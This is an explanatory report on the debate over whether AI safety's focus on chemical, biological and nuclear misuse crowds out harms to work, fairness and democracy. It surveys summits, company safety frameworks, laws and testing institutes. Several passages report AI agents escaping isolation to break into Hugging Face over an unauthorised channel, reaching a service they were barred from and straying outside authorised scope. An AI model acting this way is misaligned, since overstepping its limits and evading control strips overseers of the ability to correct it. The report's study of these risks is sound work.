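# The priority on chemical, biological and nuclear misuse in AI safety, and the case that it neglects work and democracy

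## What is the disagreement about, and who takes part in it?

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which to deal with first. Many safety researchers, the large AI companies and several government testing institutes give high priority to the risk that a model could help a small group make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and kill thousands of people. Their critics ask why this should come before harms such as a faulty program stopping a pensioner's benefit, or an employer replacing a junior copywriter with AI. Such an attack would do far more damage than a stopped benefit, but it remains a forecast, while people are living with stopped benefits now.

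In a speech in London on 1 November 2023, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, acknowledged that AI-made bioweapons could endanger millions of lives (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). She then asked whether the harm is not also existential for an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. She widened the term "AI safety" to cover all of these harms, but that leaves open which of them should get the money and the staff.

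### The terms

*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which AI policy usually treats as one category. Examples are nerve gas, a cultivated pathogen, a bomb that scatters radioactive material and an atomic bomb. *Catastrophic misuse* means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, as when terrorists consult a chatbot while planning to release a toxin.

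*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other tools such as web search. If novices succeed 5% of the time with a search engine and 15% of the time with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. If the model only repeats what the search engine would have found, the uplift is zero, even if its answers look alarming.

An *automated decision system* is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about individuals, such as a program that marks down loan applicants from certain postcodes. *Job displacement* is the loss of employment, or of openings for new workers, because AI does the work. A publisher that stops hiring trainee writers for this reason displaces workers even if it dismisses no one. *Devaluation of creative work* is a fall in the pay, demand or standing of human creative work, either because AI output competes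 with it or because companies train models on it without paying. For example, clients might halve an illustrator's fee because they can generate a passable book cover for free. *Democratic harms* damage people's ability to inform themselves, contest decisions and hold those in power to account. A flood of fabricated videos before an election would be one example. The term also covers the concentration of power in a few hands.

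Cases often fall under several of these headings. For example, a welfare office that uses an algorithm to cut off payments and offers no appeal harms the claimant and also removes a decision from public challenge.

### Misuse, loss of control and extinction

In her London speech, Harris classed cyberattacks and bioweapons as "existential threats", as many people do. This usage combines three things that need to be kept separate.

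The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments first asked for in 2023, defines *loss of control* as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Unlike misuse, loss of control does not require a person who intends the harm. *Human extinction* is an outcome that either might lead to, but both might also cause far less harm. A chemical attack that killed five thousand people, for example, would be a catastrophe but would not come close to extinction.

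A scenario can also involve both weapons and loss of control. Alex Turner, a former safety researcher at Google DeepMind, fears that AI systems with wide powers over government and the military might themselves use biological laboratories to develop a pandemic pathogen, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent (a system that acts with little human oversight) has started a biological weapons project on its own. The article's more immediate concern is that AI lowers the practical barriers for people who already mean harm.

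It has become harder to judge how remote loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues, working from evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. In July 2026, during an internal security test, OpenAI's models got past their isolation from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sky News Arabia, citing an independent investigation, reported that some 1,200 agents communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. A breach that a company can discover and end does not meet the definition of loss of control, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control, but the incident makes that definition less abstract.

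People can accept one of these dangers and reject another. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* distrusts estimates of the probability that AI destroys humanity ("p(doom)" in slang), yet it expects governments, criminals and other groups to do serious damage with AI tools that have no will of their own. Others warn about the AI system itself, rather than a person who uses it. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building it with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI.

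Most published AI safety research concerns neither extinction nor terrorism. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed AI safety papers by Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar. They found that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while the rest dealt with engineering problems and cybersecurity. Roughly two-thirds of all the papers proposed or tested a concrete remedy. The review only covers papers up to 1 November 2023, and peer-reviewed papers are a poor guide to what companies test in-house. But it shows that "the safety community" has no single ranking of harms, so an argument against one member's priorities may not apply to the others.

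### Who takes part

Before releasing a model, company safety teams want to know whether it would meaningfully help a would-be attacker, and they want to add safeguards where they cannot rule this out. Government institutes want to test models themselves rather than rely on the developer's word. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in the autumn of 2023, and the British one has since become the AI Security Institute. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the American institute's initial mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

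Biosecurity researchers want to keep dangerous knowledge and materials away from attackers without holding back medicine. This is difficult because medicine and weapons have so much in common. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who pointed out that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a bioweapon.

Specialists in the life sciences disagree about how serious the biological misuse of AI is. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published five cases of suspected biological misuse of its models. According to Wain-Hobson, in *Anthropic Park 2*, people from security and public health tended to see a danger in them, while academics tended to play it down. The virologist Marc Eloit saw no case that would have been impossible without AI, though he thought AI put the protocols within reach of more people.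 Wain-Hobson is partisan on this subject, having written weekly against risky virus research since January 2024, but he fairly points out that the users in all five cases had tried to hide who they were.

The AI Now Institute, one of the critics, studies the power of the technology industry. One of its researchers, Heidy Khlaaf, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical hazards need rigorous evaluation. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED feature, reports her example of AI models used in nuclear operations, where an unreliable system could cause a catastrophic failure without any malicious intent.

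AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin and Zurich, wants assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, investigations of actual cases, and a say for the people affected. Müller and Spielkamp set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they oppose longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, and the outsized attention to superintelligence. They do not object to testing whether AI systems help people build weapons, and readers who cite the paper against such tests go beyond what it argues.

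Trade unions and labour-minded researchers want workers to have a say before employers bring in systems that hire, monitor and dismiss them. Creators' groups want companies to ask permission and pay before training AI on their members' work. Some critics come from the AI industry. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will mediate everyone's "information diet". Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and wants slower development of the most advanced systems, shares the worry about power. In the WIRED feature he described the races between the United States and China and between companies as struggles for dominance.

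### From Bletchley to the end of 2026

The dispute took its present shape around the first AI Safety Summit, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Some objections came earlier. In July, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised the term "frontier model", which means a model at or beyond the limit of current capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him as saying that the term's meaning changes constantly and that it lets existing models escape regulation.

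In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the event, the UK government adopted the term "AI safety" while conceding that it had no agreed definition. It chose to focus the summit on two risks: misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to the OECD, the Council of Europe and other bodies, and to each country's domestic policy, so that the summit would complement existing work rather than duplicate it. It also limited attendance to around 100 participants.

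Two days before the opening, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, the federation to which most large British unions belong, coordinated it with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International and the American union federation AFL-CIO. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) also lists Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. The letter complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. It described people fired by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses "squeezed out". It dismissed "existential risks" as speculation and did not mention weapons, although misuse was half of the summit's declared focus.

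On the opening day, Amnesty International's Damini Satija said that Sunak had ignored research on how AI tools for catching benefit fraud discriminate. He had promoted such tools the week before.

The complaint about exclusion holds for workers but only partly for civil society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 46 names under academia and civil society, and 40 companies and allied bodies. It includes the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as groups concerned with extinction, but no trade union and no organisation of artists or writers. The list doesn't show who had influence at the summit, but it supports the complaint about the absence of labour better than the charge that the summit was "dominated by Big Tech".

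In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), twenty-eight countries and the European Union said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also called fairness, privacy, accountability and human rights critically important. CSIS, a Washington think tank, nonetheless judged in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion.

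By March 2024 the argument had moved to what "AI safety" means. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on human extinction from AI, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that the British were the ones narrowing it. The definition mattered in practice because it determines what falls within a safety institute's remit.

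Further summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and India in 2026. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition of the international report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability. They therefore dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The report still covers labour markets, and so the critics' concern about jobs, but it no longer covers their concerns about discrimination and copyright, the main legal grievance of creators.

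The usual sides became mixed in the autumn of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the public of serious risks and called for slower development, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong ally of the unions, announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence permanently. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, supports taking the danger seriously and describes a left split over it. Many on the left call the alarm "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so helps the companies that sell it. The science writer Philip Ball comes close to that view in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist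 Katelyn Jetelina wondered whether the warnings were accurate, a ploy before a share sale or a distraction from wealth and power, and guessed that the truth lay in between.

### The four questions

The dispute turns on four questions, and people who agree on one often part company at the next.

1. How likely is each harm, and how large? For weapons the answer depends heavily on uplift, which researchers have to estimate before any attack. For automated decisions and jobs there are records of what has already happened, though they may be incomplete.
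2. What does the public want? The union confederations behind the 2023 letter represent tens of millions of workers. That gives them standing to speak, but it does not show how those workers would rank an unfair dismissal against a pandemic.
3. Do the priorities compete? Critics fear *crowding out*, in which attention, money or law devoted to one harm reduces what goes to another. British officials assumed in 2023 that other forums would carry on with the rest. If they were right, putting weapons first costs the benefit claimant nothing.
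4. How should anyone weigh such unlike harms? One method multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, so that a small chance of a vast disaster can outweigh many certain injuries. Müller and Spielkamp reject that sum where basic rights are at stake, and better data on the other three questions would not change their minds.

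## How high does weapons misuse rank in company policies, law and government testing?

Both sides of the dispute tend to assume that AI safety work puts weapons first. Company policies, laws and the remits of the government institutes, all of which are public, do prioritize biological and chemical weapons, and less clearly nuclear ones. They rank cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control about as high, and give very little room to jobs, discrimination or democracy.

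### How a frontier safety framework works

In a frontier safety framework, a company states what it will do once its models can do certain dangerous things. Sixteen developers promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one. The frameworks consist mainly of what Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments". For example, if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use a CBRN weapon, the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use in real time.

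OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the steps. OpenAI first sets a *capability threshold*. A model reaches "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat without human involvement.

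Before releasing each new frontier model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests, since refusals would hide what a determined attacker could extract. If the automated tests suggest that the model may have reached a threshold, staff can call in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the results and the planned safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has set out safeguards that meet a stricter standard.

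Tests often don't settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Companies can also change their promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

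Even so, the new policy makes a fairly firm commitment on known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automated filters on dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. By contrast, several of its plans for automated AI research are still research projects or goals.

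### Which harms have thresholds

The table below compares five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow the comparison that Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added a new kind of level, the "tracked capability level", in some domains.

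| Developer and version | Harms with thresholds | Employment, discrimination or democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems with unintended goals; automated research and development | No threshold; Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | No threshold; OpenAI removed persuasion in this version |
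| Google DeepMind, 3.0 (September 2025) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI systems with unintended goals | Democracy only indirectly, through manipulation |
| Meta, 1.1 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | None |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | None |

None of the five has a threshold for lost jobs or discrimination. Bengio and colleagues find that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, while a minority add harms such as discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. Of the twelve frameworks they compare, eleven list biological, chemical or CBRN threats in some form, two list discrimination (from the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere), and none lists employment.

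Anthropic does address one of the critics' concerns, concentrated power, though not under the heading of democracy. Its threshold for automated research covers fields where very fast progress could upset the global balance of power. Once that threshold is reached, Anthropic recommends that developers have controls to stop even their own chief executive from getting around the rules on use. However, it says it cannot commit unconditionally to following the industry-wide recommendations.

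Some company policies cover less than the full range of "CBRN" weapons, and in practice OpenAI and Anthropic give priority mainly to biology. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It said that a working bomb requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get, and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about such weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, which do have thresholds, OpenAI tests biological capabilities first because it expects biological attacks to be worse than chemical ones. Anthropic's weapons thresholds also cover only chemical and biological weapons.

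OpenAI's rules for choosing categories help to explain the list. A harm qualifies only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible*: there is a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can follow the capability closely.
- *Severe*: thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: people could not have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
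- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: the harm is felt at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

An engineered pandemic could meet all five. A program that wrongly stops people's benefits would probably fail the fourth, since public agencies were using such programs before 2021. Mass unemployment could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would probably fail the fifth because it would build up over years in which governments could respond. The rules therefore give priority to sudden, new harms that a company can test for in a model, rather than ranking harms by size alone. This is also why nuclear weapons have no threshold, despite their destructive power.

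OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI continued to ban political manipulation in its rules for users and to investigate influence operations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that society has to respond too but argues that this does not excuse the company. It also says the category had been valuable because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it.

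A written threshold may also bind a company less than it seems to. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. So Cohere's unusually broad list of harms did not come with strong commitments. Many companies hedged major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Most scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks, because they worked from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattack. The scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or fail to meet.

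### "Catastrophic risk" in American law

GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for later regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The American statutes list dangers similar to those in the company frameworks, though lawmakers did not simply copy the companies.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

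- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's numerical threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An attack that killed sixty people would meet it but would fall short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. California's threshold is also far below Anthropic's, which refers to existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

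The requirement of a "single incident" excludes more harms than the numerical thresholds do. Suppose a model used in welfare offices wrongly ended ten thousand people's benefits over three years, and more than fifty of them became seriously ill as a result. The harm would be large enough to meet the threshold, but it would not come from one incident, and the model would have done none of the three things on the list. A wave of redundancies would fall outside the definition for the same reasons. Other laws deal with work and automated decisions, and this report later compares them with these statutes.

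New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a somewhat higher threshold than California's. It defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a CBRN weapon or through criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to California's law, with the term "catastrophic risk" and the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

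It is uncertain how much these laws will force companies to do. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one.

### How the European code came to name four risks

The critics started from a stronger position in Europe, because the AI Act of 2024 defines systemic risk to include negative effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, as well as on public health and security. But the definition covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so supporters of a narrow list of risks could also cite it.

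The dispute was most intense over the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to help show they comply with the act. Independent experts drafted it in several rounds, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society. Their first draft, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with CBRN, cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation and the automation of AI research.

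Researchers outside the process were having a similar argument. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) say they first counted only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities as intolerable. They added discrimination and socioeconomic disruption after workshops and after considering the second draft of the code. They warned that companies risked "over-indexing" on the misuse of advanced capabilities and neglecting slower harms, such as the decay of democratic norms. They didn't set exact red lines for these harms, so their paper is more useful as support for including them than as a guide to testing for them.

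By contrast, the third draft of the code, from March 2025, kept four risks that every signatory had to assess and moved risks to fundamental rights to a second list for companies to consider. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that assessing these risks had become optional. Reporters Without Borders left the talks in protest over how the code treated risks to reliable information. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act also complained that the draft narrowed what they had agreed.

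The final code, published in July 2025, names the same four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also requires companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the objectors regained some of what they had lost. But the further duties apply to these other risks only if a company finds them and judges them systemic, while it must always assess the four named risks. Bengio and colleagues counted more than two dozen signatories in December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta.

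The code did bring one of the critics' concerns back into OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four categories and includes in it election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes. But OpenAI sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control, and none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, because their effect depends on how people spread and receive the material. It also means that no test result for manipulation would trigger action as one for biology would.

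### What the government institutes test

Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said then that the institute would study the most serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government set up a team in the institute to work on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

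If Alondra Nelson was right that the British had taken a narrow view from the start, this was less of a break than the new name suggests. But the government now explicitly excluded some subjects. Those it kept go beyond weapons to include fraud and child abuse, common crimes that already harm people.

The American institute changed more because its first mandate had been so broad. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new remit does not cover bias or jobs. The centre leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and represents American interests against foreign regulation that the department considers burdensome.

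There is a practical case for a narrow remit. Albergotti compared the broad American mandate to asking the federal workplace safety agency to handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions as well. He also reported a worry that if officials grouped content moderation with bioweapons, conservatives would dismiss all of AI safety as "woke". A testing body with a few dozen biologists and security engineers is also poorly equipped to judge a hiring dispute. This is a good reason to give the work to someone else, but it helps the person refused a job only if another body takes on that work.

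### What stopped work in 2026

Written policies show which risks companies intend to treat as serious. In 2026 it became possible to see what would make them stop work, mainly cyber capability and agents that went beyond their instructions.

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that two developments had shown the growing risks: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

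Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed the designation. Its *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This was the first model OpenAI placed at Critical, the highest level in its framework, and it did so because of the model's hacking ability rather than any biological risk.

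In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an agent in training reached a public chatbot service that it should not have been able to reach. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

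Anthropic's six-week delay to the initial training of new advanced models should not be counted here, because the company said it had nothing to do with any safety incident (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026). OpenAI's internal commitment is also open to dispute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covered a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained.

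Companies still regard weapons as a serious matter despite these events. They halted work over things that models had done or had shown they could do in tests. For biological weapons, they had mostly put safeguards in place earlier, and a working safeguard leaves no reason to pause. They also kept refining their weapons rules. Anthropic (2026) lists a May revision of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, meant to better match the danger the company had in mind. Weapons misuse is therefore one leading priority among several, though it wasn't the most urgent one in 2026.

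This shift changes little for the critics, because the harms that gained attention were other catastrophic ones already on the companies' lists. Around the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They also mentioned the concentration of power, but they offered competition between companies as the remedy rather than a threshold.

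Outside scrutiny has also moved toward loss of control. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI then named four independent evaluators to work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Another, METR, will assess how well OpenAI monitors its largest training run of one type. None of the four assignments concerns biological weapons, hiring, benefits or elections.

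## Why do safety researchers put weapons misuse first?

Reporters at the news site Axios ask nearly every AI leader they meet which danger worries them most, and almost all privately name a lethal pathogen that spreads too fast to stop, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The article calls this plausible rather than likely. It also cites a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, so the figure is not an estimate for a pandemic.

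People who put weapons misuse first draw on six arguments, and it is possible to accept some and reject others. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contains many of them.

### Scale

A bomb or a cloud of gas kills only the people it reaches, so the attacker's supplies limit the number of deaths. A contagious pathogen copies itself in each person it infects, so a small release could in principle kill millions before people become immune or governments contain it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the estimate that smallpox killed five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520 alone.

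This is a reason to put weapons first only if attackers could obtain such a pathogen, and if doctors and governments could not contain it in time. The smallpox epidemic supports neither point, because Europeans brought the disease by accident to people who had no immunity. The same article describes a deliberate attempt in 1763, when the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred people died in Ohio Country, but nobody knows how many of those deaths he caused. So disease has killed on this scale, but history doesn't show that people can cause such an epidemic on purpose.

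Defences might also keep the toll down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cleaner indoor air, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and the use of AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Amodei replies that a pathogen spreads on its own, while defenders have to find, vaccinate and treat huge numbers of people very quickly. He worries less about cyberattacks because they are much less likely to kill and defenders have some hope of keeping up with them. His reply is more convincing for an unfamiliar pathogen than for one that countries already have vaccines against.

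### Irreversibility

Nobody can recall a pathogen after releasing it, whereas a welfare office that discovers a faulty program can switch it off, restore the payments and compensate the claimants.

Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing organisms might be unable to break them down, so mirror organisms could spread uncontrollably and in the worst case destroy all other life. A group of scientists warned in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within one to a few decades. Both the timing and the effects are very uncertain, and Amodei thinks only an AI far more capable than today's could speed up the work much.

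The contrast with other harms holds only if people can reverse those harms, and often they can't. Switching off a program prevents new errors, but it doesn't give back a year in prison or a home that someone lost when the payments stopped. Some AI harms may even be impossible to stop. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei warns of "potentially permanent" repression by autocratic governments and of an economy stuck with extreme inequality.

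A defender of the argument can answer that priority should depend on whether anyone can stop the harm from growing. Officials can stop a faulty benefits program once they notice it, but a person who releases a pathogen cannot stop the epidemic. That is a good reason to rank a pandemic above a faulty benefits program, provided that officials do notice and are willing to act, but it is not a reason to rank a pandemic above a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

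### Access

Very few people have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. Amodei thinks people with the skill are less likely to have the wish, since someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose. He fears that AI will give the expert's skill to the "disturbed loner" who has only the wish.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a country of 50 million people, one person in a million wants to kill on a vast scale and one in ten thousand has the skill to do it. If the desire and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.005. If an AI model gave everyone the skill, that number would rise to 50.

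The argument therefore assumes that lack of knowledge holds attackers back, that models can supply it in practice, and that some of the people who gain the ability will use it. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, accept the first two assumptions. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), they warned in an April 2026 statement that AI is reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. On the other side, Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many headlines give the impression that any malicious person can now get a sophisticated biological weapon.

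A 2023 demonstration shows how hard the risk of weapons misuse is to judge. Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing next to the White House. The contents could have caused a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) present the story as a sign of how quickly the barriers to making such weapons have fallen. But Casagrande was an expert who could tell good advice from bad, so his demonstration is weak evidence of what a novice could do.

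Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 14 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and tens of thousands of followers but failed with biological weapons, so sceptics reason that one person using a chatbot should find it even harder to succeed. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen (2026) thinks that if American officials had known this history better after the attacks of September 2001, they might have been more sceptical that al-Qaida could carry out a large attack of this kind.

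*AI and Cheap Weapons* argues that a capable AI could have corrected Aum's mistakes. The cult had plenty of resources but understood its weapons poorly. It grew harmless strains, hoping they would kill, and its sarin was impure. The argument is a fair reply to the claim that Aum's failure proves the task impossible, but it doesn't settle whether written advice can replace laboratory practice. Researchers have tested this in trials, with mixed results.

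Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that few people would attempt a biological attack. It may infect the attacker, it can't easily single out particular victims, and it takes months of patient work that most disturbed people would not manage. He replies that motives change, that ideological groups have shown great patience, and that it only has to happen once. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he thinks the risk becomes serious over several years and millions of people. However, a single attempt is less alarming if most attempts fail.

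### Leverage

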